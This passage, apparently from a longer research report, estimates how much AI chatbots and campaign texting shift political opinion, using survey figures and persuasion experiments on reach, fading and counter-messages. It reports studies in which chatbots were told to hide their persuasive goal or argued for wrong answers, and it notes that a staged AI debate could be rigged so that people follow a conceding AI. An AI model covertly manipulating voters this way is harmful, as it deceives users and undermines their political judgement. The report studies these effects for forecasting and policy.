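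The table below shows how each definition changes a forecast, using an L of 3 points for an ordinary assistant with a clear lean and a D of 0.5. It also includes Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in which about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

| What people said they did | Date | R | R × L × D |
|---|---|---|---|
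| Used a chatbot for anything | February 2026 | 49% | 0.74 points |
| Used one, at least occasionally, to inform themselves about politics | April 2026 | 44% | 0.66 points |
| Got news from one, even if rarely | August 2025 | 25% | 0.38 points |
| Used one for getting news | February 2026 | 13% | 0.20 points |
| Got news from one often or sometimes | August 2025 | 9% | 0.14 points |
| Were using one for information about the 2026 elections | October 2026 | 8% | 0.12 points |
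| Had asked one for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | October 2026 | 3% | 0.05 points |

The top row's forecast is about 15 times the bottom row's, although L and D are the same in every row. The top row is wrong for almost any political forecast because it includes people who only ask for recipes or help with spreadsheets. For attitudes to a prominent policy, the news rows are the closest match, and an R of 10% to 25% seems reasonable. The news rows may still miss people who ask about their rent and get an answer that mentions rent control. For a choice between candidates, the 8% is a better starting point.

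The bottom row is the closest to "asked it how to vote", but people who asked didn't necessarily get a recommendation. When Johnson raised his political principles, ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, then offered to compare candidates on criteria he chose. A forecaster who applied the effect of a chatbot instructed to promote one candidate to the 3% would be modeling conversations that mostly didn't happen.

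The 44% looks too high to use as R. If it and Pew's 49% were both correct for the same population, nine in ten chatbot users would have used one to inform themselves about politics. But only about half of Pew's chatbot users got news from one, even rarely. Verasight's respondents may use AI more than the average adult, and anyone who has used it for this even once can truthfully choose an answer other than "never".

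Surveys about elections disagree too. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled by Change Research in May said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. That is nearly double Pew's 8%, but Change Research asked about plans, which people don't always carry out. Pew finished its survey more than two weeks before election day, so some people may have turned to a chatbot later. The final share was probably between 8% and 15%.

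The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, surveyed 2,499 people about Britain's 2024 general election. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, report that as many as 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, had used AI to look for political information relevant to their vote. Pew's corresponding figure for American chatbot users two years later was 15%. The questions and samples differed, and a general election may send more people looking for information than a midterm does, so political use probably didn't halve while chatbots were spreading. Even for a past election, a forecaster should allow R to be wrong by a factor of two.

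The share of voters reached can also differ from the share of adults reached. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and over. If people aged 50 and over cast 60% of the votes, R among voters would be about 7%.

All these figures leave out people who see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google places AI-written summaries above many results. caucusai notes that nobody knows what share of political searches produces one. If half of those searchers saw a summary, R would be 31%, about four times the figure for election use of chatbots. But reading a few sentences above a list of links is much less exposure than a conversation, so this group needs its own L. Applying the conversational L to them too would make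 the forecast far too high.

### Campaigns that text voters

In 2026, a growing number of American campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that are built on the same kind of model as ChatGPT and that campaigns load with approved material. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use it to record what voters care about and, in some cases, to try to change their minds.

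In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached roughly half that target.

The most detailed response rates come from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which also sells AI texting and so has an interest in reporting high rates. He told NPR that about 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, if a campaign texted a million voters, 50,000 to 100,000 would reply, and 5,000 to 20,000 would exchange ten or more texts. R is 5% to 10% for any reply, but only 0.5% to 2% for a conversation even roughly like those in the experiments.

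Santalucia also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. This rate fits the other figures if "conversation" means a sustained exchange, or if many voters got more than one text. The two explanations give different values of R.

If L is 5 pp, at the lower end of the results from Canada's election, and D is 0.5, the gain among people who have a long exchange is 2.5 pp. For the campaign with a million recipients, that is 125 to 500 extra votes, before accounting for fading or the other side's response. Applying the same 2.5 pp to everyone who answered would raise the estimate to between 1,250 and 2,500 votes, but L applies only to people who have a long exchange, not to someone who just replies "who is this?"

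Even the lower estimate may be too high. Survey participants in the 707-issue experiments continued for seven turns on average, while at least 80% of voters who reply to a text stop before the tenth message, according to Santalucia's figures. Texts also tend to be short, and the AI in the debater study was less persuasive when it had to reply briefly and slowly.

Counts of replies and conversations measure reach, and an election win doesn't show that the texts changed votes. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, the group Defend Our Courts worked with Convos on an assistant to help Chris Taylor by texting voters the group had identified as undecided. Taylor won, but she might have won by the same margin without it. To measure the assistant's effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters to text. The result would already include R, as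 does the 2.4 pp from the New Haven canvassing experiment.

Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that ordinary campaign texts have a small effect on turnout. An AI that answers questions might have a larger effect than a one-way message, but only on the few people who write back. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that anyone the company Convos has texted can message the same number with a question at any later point in the campaign, which could increase how many people write back. A response rate measured in the first few days would miss those later conversations.

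### Voters' dislike of AI outreach

Response rates could also fall if people object to hearing from a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with their position and wanted to contact people about the issue. The description randomly varied whether the contact was a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

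On five of the six outcomes, people in both countries judged the AI version more harshly. They rated it less acceptable by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it. But the AI made almost no difference to how interested they were in taking part, which is the outcome that bears most directly on R. The estimated changes were +0.02 points in the US and −0.03 in the UK, and the margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points in either country.

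Stated interest is a poor predictor of the level of R, though. Average interest was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, close to the middle of the scale, while 90% or more of the voters in Santalucia's account never answered. The comparison between human and AI may be more reliable than the averages themselves, since people probably overstate their interest in both. This comparison suggests that telling voters about the AI in the first message, as North Dakota and California require, would not necessarily lower the response rate by much.

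Dislike may matter more over time. The AI version made people more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns, by 0.38 points in the US and 0.50 in the UK (about 6 and 8 points on a 100-point scale). Many voters already get more texts than they want. One Ohio woman told NPR that she sometimes received five a day, and Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it. A response rate from 2026, when few campaigns used AI, is therefore likely to be too high for a year when most campaigns use it.

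### Who opts in

A survey experiment with forced exposure averages over people who would answer a campaign's text or ask an assistant about an election and people who would not. If p is the share of people who would opt in, τ₁ the effect on them and τ₀ the effect on the rest, then

L = p × τ₁ + (1 − p) × τ₀

but the shift in ordinary life, leaving other factors aside, is only p × τ₁.

Suppose the survey average L is 8 points and the share of people who would opt in, p, is 10%. If the conversation moves those people by 4 points, it must move the others by about 8.4, and the population shift is 0.4 points. If it moves them by 16 points, it must move the others by about 7.1, and the population shift is 1.6 points. The shift is four times as large in the second case, although L is the same and the effect on the others is similar. When p is small, L therefore contains very little information about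 the effect on people who would opt in, which is the effect the forecast depends on.

In the identity, selection belongs in D. Selection alone would make D 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. The suggested D range of 0.3 to 1 for conversations that users start already allows for some selection, so discounting for it again in R would count it twice.

Evidence is mixed on whether voters who use chatbots for political information are more or less persuadable than other voters. In the Change Research poll, only 9% of voters who were undecided about which party to support for Congress expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. If 10% of all voters are undecided, they would make up only about 6% of those who expect to use chatbots this way. The people whose votes are easiest to win would then be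 under-represented in the audience, as in Zaller's account of reception. But the same poll found more interest in chatbots among voters under 35 (21%) than among those over 65 (8%), and among voters of colour (21%) than among white voters (12%). caucusai regards some of these groups as among the most persuadable in recent elections.

The route also affects who opts in. In the UK half of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking to an AI instead of a person. The American result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. If that pattern holds outside a survey, chatbots could reach people whom canvassers can't. American participants who saw AI as risky were less interested in the AI version, so people who reply to a chatbot that discloses it is an AI may trust it more than average.

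Researchers can measure selection directly by letting some participants choose what they see. Arceneaux and Johnson (2013) did this with partisan television news in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*. Some participants had to watch a partisan programme, while others could switch to entertainment. The news had less effect on the group with a choice, partly because many of them changed the channel. In other experiments, Arceneaux and Johnson asked people what they would rather watch and then assigned programmes at random. The news tended to have a weaker effect on people who preferred news, its usual audience, than on those who preferred entertainment.

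The effect is smaller in the group with a choice because some people left and those who stayed reacted less. A forecaster who used the whole reduction as D and then multiplied by R would double-count the people who left. The experiments that asked about preferences avoid this because they estimate the effect separately for people who would have chosen the programme.

A later experiment of this type found less difference between the groups. *Persuading the Enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) combined free choice with random assignment and found that partisan media could polarise both their regular audience and people who would normally avoid them. Choice can also make an effect last longer. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012), participants who could choose what they read about health care policy over several sessions kept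 the opinion they had formed from the first argument they saw and rejected later arguments.

These experiments used television and written material. People who ask a chatbot about a ballot differ from people who watch partisan news for pleasure, because many of the chatbot users want help with a decision they haven't made. This difference could reverse the pattern that Arceneaux and Johnson found. An AI experiment could easily test this by asking participants, before assigning them to groups, whether they had ever raised the subject with an assistant or would want to. The effect among those who say yes would be a much better value of L for unprompted use than the average across all participants.

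## Repeated exposure and fading effects

A person adds one to R whether they have asked an assistant about rent control once or every week for a year. The accumulation factor, A, accounts for that difference.

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure the effect of one conversation about an issue. Multiplying that effect by the number of conversations people have doesn't give a sound estimate of the total, even for two conversations, because part of the first effect has faded by the second conversation and the assistant may have few new arguments left. For larger numbers, the result can be impossible. A chatbot with a basic instruction to persuade moved participants by 8.3 points, so multiplying by thirty conversations would give 249 points on a 100-point scale.

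Daily use of an assistant also involves little exposure on any one political issue. Suppose someone has 150 conversations a month, 1% of them concern politics, and those are spread equally over ten issues. Each issue then comes up about once every seven months. The effective exposure could be larger if opinions on related issues move together, as they seemed to in the Yale experiment, where summaries of a 1919 strike shifted opinions about strikes in general. But for most users and most issues, the main question is how much of a single conversation's effect lasts.

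### How long one conversation's effect lasts

Chen and colleagues resurveyed about two-thirds of the participants in their college-tuition study after five weeks and found that 57% of Claude's effect on the agreement scale remained. From sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 76%. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case kept 56% of its effect, so persuasion by a chatbot doesn't appear to fade at an unusual rate.

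In the 707-issue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Effects on candidate preference may fade slightly faster. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on Lin and colleagues' election experiments, reports that roughly one-third of the effect remained after a month. If the conversation initially moved people by 2 to 3 points, less than 1 point would remain.

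OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect size of 0.8% one week after voice conversations with the model. This is weak evidence of faster fading, because the voice model was initially less persuasive than a human.

The effects of television advertising seem to fade faster, judging by the governor's race that Gerber and colleagues studied. It is hard for an effect to last during an election campaign because voters keep hearing new arguments from both sides.

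At the other extreme, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found an effect that did not fade over two months. Participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. Other studies of factual beliefs, including work on climate science and on fact-checks about COVID-19, have found rapid fading, so this effect may have lasted for some reason other than people holding on to facts longer than opinions. The conspiracy result is therefore a poor guide to how long a change in someone's view of tax policy will last.

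The longest follow-up of AI persuasion comes from the study of debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same political positions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. The follow-up was not preregistered (the researchers had not published a plan for it in advance), but it used the same statistical models as the preregistered experiments.

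Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and by then there was no detectable effect on how much they donated. But the charity kept the money they had given on the day of the experiment. Fading matters for forecasts of future behaviour, but it doesn't undo past signatures, donations or early votes.

### A model of fading and build-up

A simple model of repeated exposure divides time into equal periods, with one conversation in each. Let e be the immediate effect of a conversation, and r the fraction of any existing effect that survives until the next one. The total effect E right after conversation number t is

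E(t) = r × E(t − 1) + e

After n conversations, this comes to e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r). The total stops growing once the amount that fades in each period equals the amount that a new conversation adds. It then stays at

e / (1 − r)

Dividing by e gives A = 1 / (1 − r). The table uses e = 1.5 points, the value an ordinary assistant with a clear lean would produce if L is 3 points and D is 0.5.

| Conversations so far | Simple multiplication | r = 0.4 | r = 0.9 |
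|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 18.0 | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| Very many | No limit | 2.5 | 15.0 |

If the effect fades as it did with GPT-4o, monthly conversations correspond to an r of roughly 0.4, and the user ends up with 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If it fades as it did in the tuition experiment, weekly conversations correspond to an r of roughly 0.9, and the user ends up with 10 times the effect of one conversation.

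These totals apply right after the latest conversation. If the monthly user's last conversation was a month before an election, only 1 of the 2.5 points would remain on election day.

The model relies on the assumptions that the effect fades at a constant rate and that every conversation adds the same amount, but neither fits the evidence well.

### Fading that slows down

If 57% of an effect remains after five weeks and the rate of fading is constant, the effect halves about every six weeks. After ten months, or roughly seven half-lives, less than 1% would remain. The next table repeats this calculation for the other follow-ups.

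| Conversation | Share remaining | Half-life at a constant rate | Implied share after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, 2024–25 elections | About 33% after one month | 3 weeks | Under 0.1% |
| GPT-4o on British policies | 36–42% after one month | 3 to 3.5 weeks | Under 0.1% |
| Claude on college tuition | 57% after five weeks | 6 weeks | 0.7% |
| AI in the debater study | 14% after a median of ten months | 15 weeks | 14% |

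The tuition result and the ten-month result are hard to reconcile, but sampling error could explain much of the gap. If the true share after five weeks were 76%, a constant rate of decay would leave about 9% after ten months, which is within the margin of error around the 14% (3% to 26%). Some participants in the debater study also answered after only five months.

The GPT-4o result is harder to reconcile with a constant rate. The same research group obtained it, also using British participants and 0–100 ratings, and it implies that only about 1% of the effect would remain after five months. The gap is large, although the comparison isn't exact because the two studies used different models and issues.

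A better explanation is that fading starts fast and then slows. Baum and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby in which the effect of newspaper opinion articles fell by about half in ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month.

One way to model this is to split the effect into a part that fades quickly and a part that fades slowly. If 55% of the effect has a half-life of one week and 45% has a half-life of six months, 43% remains after one month and 14% after ten months, close to what the two British studies found. Other combinations would fit just as well, because there are only a few data points and they come from different experiments.

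The slow-fading part of the effect matters little after one conversation but a great deal after many. With monthly conversations and a constant r of 0.4, A settles at 1.7. With the two-speed version, A reaches 3.7 after a year and eventually 4.7, because this part of each conversation's effect remains when the next ones take place. A follow-up at one month can't distinguish these cases. If later conversations add as much as the first, a forecaster who relies on that follow-up alone could underestimate the effect of long-term use by more than half.

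### Whether later exposures add as much

Baum and colleagues tested whether the effects of reading partisan news add up. In November 2017, they had people read a short article, either about legalising marijuana from Fox News or MSNBC, or about grocery shopping. A week later, they assigned them another. If effects add up, people who read two Fox articles should end up more conservative than people who read about groceries first and then a Fox article.

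The experiment found no reliable evidence that reading two articles had a larger effect than reading one, but it had little chance of detecting a difference because the relevant part of the study spread 1,194 people over nine combinations of articles. For Fox, the range of uncertainty for the effect of two articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. The second article could therefore have doubled the effect, added nothing or reversed it.

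Baum and colleagues calculated that even a simplified version of the experiment, with one news channel and three groups, would need 11,028 people to detect a doubling of the effect. They concluded that experiments can't realistically settle the question for partisan media. The problem is less severe for AI because its effect is larger, and the required sample shrinks with the square of the effect. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations. An AI effect of 8.3 points is about twice that if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, so about 2,800 people would be enough to detect a doubling. Under the additive model with an r of 0.4, two conversations a month apart would have only 1.4 times the effect of one. Detecting that increase would take about 17,000 people, still far fewer than took part in the 707-issue experiments.

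In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research. The closest existing design is that of the *Talk2AI* dataset (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), for which 770 Italian adults each talked to the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. Researchers can use these ratings to see whether people report less change each week, but not to estimate A, because every participant talked to an AI. The 770 people who completed all four weeks may also be unusual, since 2,644 had registered.

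Without a direct test, the evidence on later conversations is indirect, and it points in several directions.

#### Saturation

Later conversations will add less if people have already heard the arguments or if their opinions can't shift much further. Baum and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky in which a second exposure to like-minded partisan news polarised people further, but by less than the first. They also cite work on news framing in which repetition had no additional effect.

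Something similar happens within a single conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions turn by turn in long discussions with language models and found that changes became rarer as the discussions went on. After about twenty turns, most people kept the position they had. But this result only covers one sitting, and people might change their positions again a month later, after forgetting much of what they heard.

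To add saturation to the model, suppose an assistant's arguments could never move the average user by more than 10 points, and each conversation closes 15% of the remaining gap. The first conversation still adds 1.5 points. With an r of 0.9, the total now settles at 6.4 points instead of 15, but with an r of 0.4 it falls only from 2.5 to 2.3. Saturation therefore matters most for frequent users, for whom the additive model gives its least plausible results.

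#### Growing trust

Later conversations could instead be more persuasive than earlier ones if people come to trust an assistant that has been useful. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. As the days passed, they rated it as more competent, more useful and closer to them, and said they were more willing to take its advice. This reported willingness rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per day, or 0.3 by the end.

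This is evidence that familiarity builds trust, but every participant talked to an AI, so some of the increase might come from answering the same questions five times. The AI was also helping people with their own problems, and someone who takes its advice about a family conflict may not trust it as much on immigration.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of a track record more directly. Participants answered reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. Some participants learned after each discussion whether their final answer was correct. They followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Participants who got no feedback followed the accurate AI 38% of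 the time and the wrong one 48%.

Trust started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. It did not grow with good advice. This is a reason not to raise e for regular users, who probably trusted the assistant before their first political question. It is also a reason not to lower e much, because political questions rarely have a clear correct answer that would reveal the assistant's errors. Each discussion was about a different question, so the experiment doesn't show whether effects on one opinion add up over repeated discussions.

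#### Fatigue and distrust

Users who catch an assistant misleading them may discount what it tells them later. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) looked at participants who stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while a model argued for a wrong one. These participants went along with the model much less often on later questions. The researchers did not control who noticed the deception, so those who did may have been more sceptical throughout.

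Distrust can also reduce the number of conversations. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, willingness to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and general trust in chatbots fell by 0.1. These declines, small even after an explicit warning, would lower the dose for most users. They would lower R only if people stopped asking about politics altogether.

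### Choosing a value for A

For a single conversation, the two-speed version gives an average A of about 0.6 if the conversation happened at an unknown time in the past month, and about 0.26 if it happened at an unknown time in the past year.

For someone who discusses the same issue every month, the range is much wider. A averages 0.6 over the month if each new conversation only restores the effect to its original level, but eventually averages about 4 if each one adds its full effect. The evidence for diminishing effects is limited but more relevant to political opinions than the evidence for growing trust, so a value of about 1.5 seems reasonable, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to about 4. Weekly discussion could push A higher, but few people are likely to discuss one issue that often outside a long campaign or without a personal interest in it.

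Values of A from follow-up surveys already include some of the effect of opposing arguments, because participants kept reading the news and talking to friends between surveys. Some of what looks like forgetting is a response to those arguments. A forecaster who uses these values shouldn't subtract the same effect again in C.

A also has to cover the same period as R. Suppose 2% of adults ask an assistant about a policy each month, with different people asking each time. Over a year, R is 24% and A is 0.26, so R × A is about 6%. Leaving A at 1 would make the forecast almost four times as high. Counting only the past month's users, with an R of 2% and an A of 0.6, gives about 1%, because it leaves out the effect that remains from earlier in the year, which is most of the total.

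## Competing messages and what AI replaces

Most experiments behind L, D and A compare people who heard an AI's case with people who heard nothing about the issue. Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side, and many would have got their information somewhere else if they hadn't used a chatbot. C, the counterfactual factor, has to account for both, and researchers have measured it less directly than any other factor.

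Suppose a chatbot persuades a tenant to support rent control. A landlords' group could then send her the opposing case and win her back. A rival chatbot could persuade someone else to oppose rent control, leaving average opinion unchanged even though two people have changed their minds. Or the tenant might have read an article in favour of rent control that evening if she hadn't been chatting, so that the AI made no difference to her opinion. The chatbot has no net effect on average opinion in any of these cases, but each requires different evidence. Researchers need experiments with two-sided messages to study replies like the landlords', figures on who has access to AI to study rival chatbots, and surveys of people's habits to study what AI replaces.

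### Opposing messages that reach the same person

Most early experiments on framing (presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out) showed each participant only one side. *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Sniderman and Theriault, 2004) also showed some participants both sides. One of the questions was whether to allow a group with extreme views to hold a public rally. Mentioning free speech increased support for allowing the rally and mentioning the risk of violence reduced it, but people who read both considerations tended to choose the side that fitted the values they already held.

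Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also varied how strong the arguments were. They had other people rate arguments about limiting a city's growth, then gave participants different mixtures of strong and weak ones. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often, and a weak argument sometimes pushed people towards the opposing side. Counting messages is therefore a poor way to estimate C. For example, a slogan on a leaflet probably won't offset ten minutes of detailed argument from a chatbot.

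*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) found that when days or weeks separated two messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. *Counter-Framing Effects*, also by Chong and Druckman, describes the same tendency among people who are motivated to form strong opinions early.

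The order of messages affects people's final opinions more than it affects the AI's contribution. Suppose a chatbot moves the tenant 4 points towards rent control, 40% of that shift remains after a month, and the tenant then receives an equally strong opposing message.

| What she has heard | Her position, relative to where she started |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the chatbot, a month ago | +1.6 |
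| Only the opposing message, today | −4.0 |
| Both | −2.4 |

The landlords' message had the larger effect. If they would have sent it anyway, she is still 1.6 points closer to the chatbot's side than she would have been without the chatbot. The AI's contribution is then the same as if the landlords had stayed silent, and C is 1. If they wrote to her only because the chatbot had, the AI has indirectly moved her 2.4 points away from rent control, and C is −1.5.

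A forecaster who wants to isolate the AI's contribution should therefore leave the other side's ordinary campaigning out of C and count only the opposition that the AI provokes. This assumes that the effects of the AI and the ordinary campaigning add. If the conversation had given her a firm opinion, so that the landlords' message moved her by only 2 points, she would end at −0.4, compared with −4.0 without the conversation. The chatbot's contribution would then be 3.6 points, more than twice what it would have been without opposition.

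Few experiments have let AIs argue both sides to the same person. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models defend different answers to questions about a text that the human judge couldn't see. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. This is encouraging for questions that have a right answer, since the side with better evidence has an advantage. Most disputes about rent control also involve values, and in those disputes two equally good models might cancel out each other's influence.

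Adding a second AI doesn't guarantee balance either. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment with 480 people in Japan that paired a persuading AI with a second one. In one version, the second AI answered each of the persuader's points with a counter-argument. The paper's title refers to its finding that when the second AI gives way, people tend to go along too. A campaign could exploit this by staging a debate in which the opposing AI is persuaded.

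### Warnings as a competing message

A warning competes with the chatbot's message without addressing the issue under discussion. Three papers released in 2026 tested warnings shown just before a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Americans that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

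In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that promoted a policy. Some saw a label identifying it as an AI, and others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a more general lesson. They explained in a few sentences that developers and others can instruct language models to persuade, and that a model may select facts that favor one side.

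| What people learned before the conversation | Study | Reduction in opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | None detectable |
| ChatGPT is biased against their party (short version) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| ChatGPT is biased against their party (strong version) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| Language models can have instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
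| The chatbot's purpose and instructions | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | About 50% |

The label failed because 98–99% of participants knew that they were talking to an AI even without it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and this result suggests that a forecaster should not lower C because of that rule. A rule requiring campaigns to disclose a chatbot's purpose would be a better reason to lower C, because disclosing the purpose reduced the estimated effect on all 60 policies in the experiment. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen policies on which AI was already known to be persuasive.

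The reductions may be smaller in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study because ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. People may accept a correction from a source they distrust if the evidence is good enough. The strong warning still greatly reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception, from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with it.

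Orchinik and Rand may understate how much a warning reduces persuasion. Their chatbot argued against the participant's view except when that view was near the middle of the scale, and people who give extreme answers tend to give slightly milder ones when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. So some of the average 8.4-point change without a warning was probably not persuasion, and a warning couldn't have prevented it. If 2 of the 8.4 points arose this way, a warning that removed 4 points would have cut the measured change by 48% but persuasion by 63%.

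Warned participants stayed engaged. Those who saw the strong bias message wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, and people who knew the chatbot's instructions sent slightly more messages than those who didn't. But these participants all had to hold a conversation. A voter at home can close the window when she learns that a campaign has told its chatbot to persuade her, so disclosure might also lower R.

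If a share w of the people reached have a warning in mind, and a warning cuts the effect by a share k, warnings multiply C by 1 − w × k. With k at 0.5, universal disclosure (w = 1) would halve C, but C would fall by 10% if a fifth of users remembered a warning (w = 0.2). Participants saw the warnings moments before chatting, so a lesson from a year earlier would probably reduce the effect less. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears every day.

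Most real warnings about political bias come from politicians, and they reach one party more than the other. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", and even without seeing a warning, Republicans in the experiment were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Values of L measured in America since then already reflect some of that distrust, so a forecaster should reduce C only for warnings that spread after L was measured.

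### Opposing campaigns that cancel in the average

Two campaigns with rival chatbots produce a net shift of

R₁ × E₁ − R₂ × E₂

where each R is the share of voters that a campaign's chatbot reaches and each E is the effect on a person reached. The result is zero if both campaigns reach equally many people and persuade them equally well.

Competing messages may not cancel out even if they reach equal numbers of people. In the experiment before the 2024 US election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as Bailey and Torres describe. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pro-Trump chatbot produced a shift of just over two points in the other direction. If each chatbot had talked to the same number of opposing voters, the average person reached would have moved almost 1 point towards Harris. The gap could be partly chance, and it may have more to do with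 those two candidates than with Democrats and Republicans in general.

#### Unequal access

Unequal access to AI could create a larger gap. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that campaigns with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case or better human advocates. In their experiments, the AI had about twice the effect of professional canvassers, so if one campaign used AI and another reached equally many people with canvassers, the AI campaign would keep about half of its effect. The AI's lead over humans was also wider among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th), so unequal access would matter most on obscure questions.

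These figures apply to text conversations. Canvassers usually talk to voters on the doorstep, where they may be more persuasive and where an AI has no obvious way to compete. The advantage of having access to an AI model may also be brief, because a rival can usually use the same model in the next campaign.

#### Unequal use by party

If one party's supporters use chatbots more than the other's, more of them are exposed to persuasion. In the Change Research poll, 17% of voters backing Republicans for Congress and 15% of those backing Democrats expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Suppose the two groups are the same size, all of these voters use chatbots as expected, and the chatbots persuade 2% of each party's users to switch to the other party. Democrats would gain 0.34% of Republican voters and lose 0.30% of their own, a net gain of 0.02% of the electorate, so the current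 difference in use is too small to matter.

That could change if AI becomes a partisan symbol. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, prompted partly by AI companies' political donations. If use among Democrats fell to 5%, the net gain in the same example would rise to 0.12% of the electorate. The boycott would help the Democrats here by keeping their voters away from Republican chatbots. It would hurt them if chatbots mainly encouraged existing supporters to vote, as turnout evidence suggests they sometimes do.

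#### Decisions by the makers

Competition between campaigns also depends on the companies that make the models. If both sides use the same model, its maker decides whether it will argue equally well for each. A maker that permits one side's arguments and refuses the other's would push the second campaign towards a different model, and the choice of model can matter a great deal. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the share of people moved was 6.9 percentage points higher with the strongest model than with the weakest.

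Governments can influence several AI companies at once. Trump has issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and in December 2025 Reuters reported that AI suppliers would have to measure political bias in order to sell to federal agencies. Rules like these might make assistants more balanced or give them a different lean. Either way, if many assistants change in the same direction, their effects on users' opinions can't offset each other.

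### What people would otherwise have used

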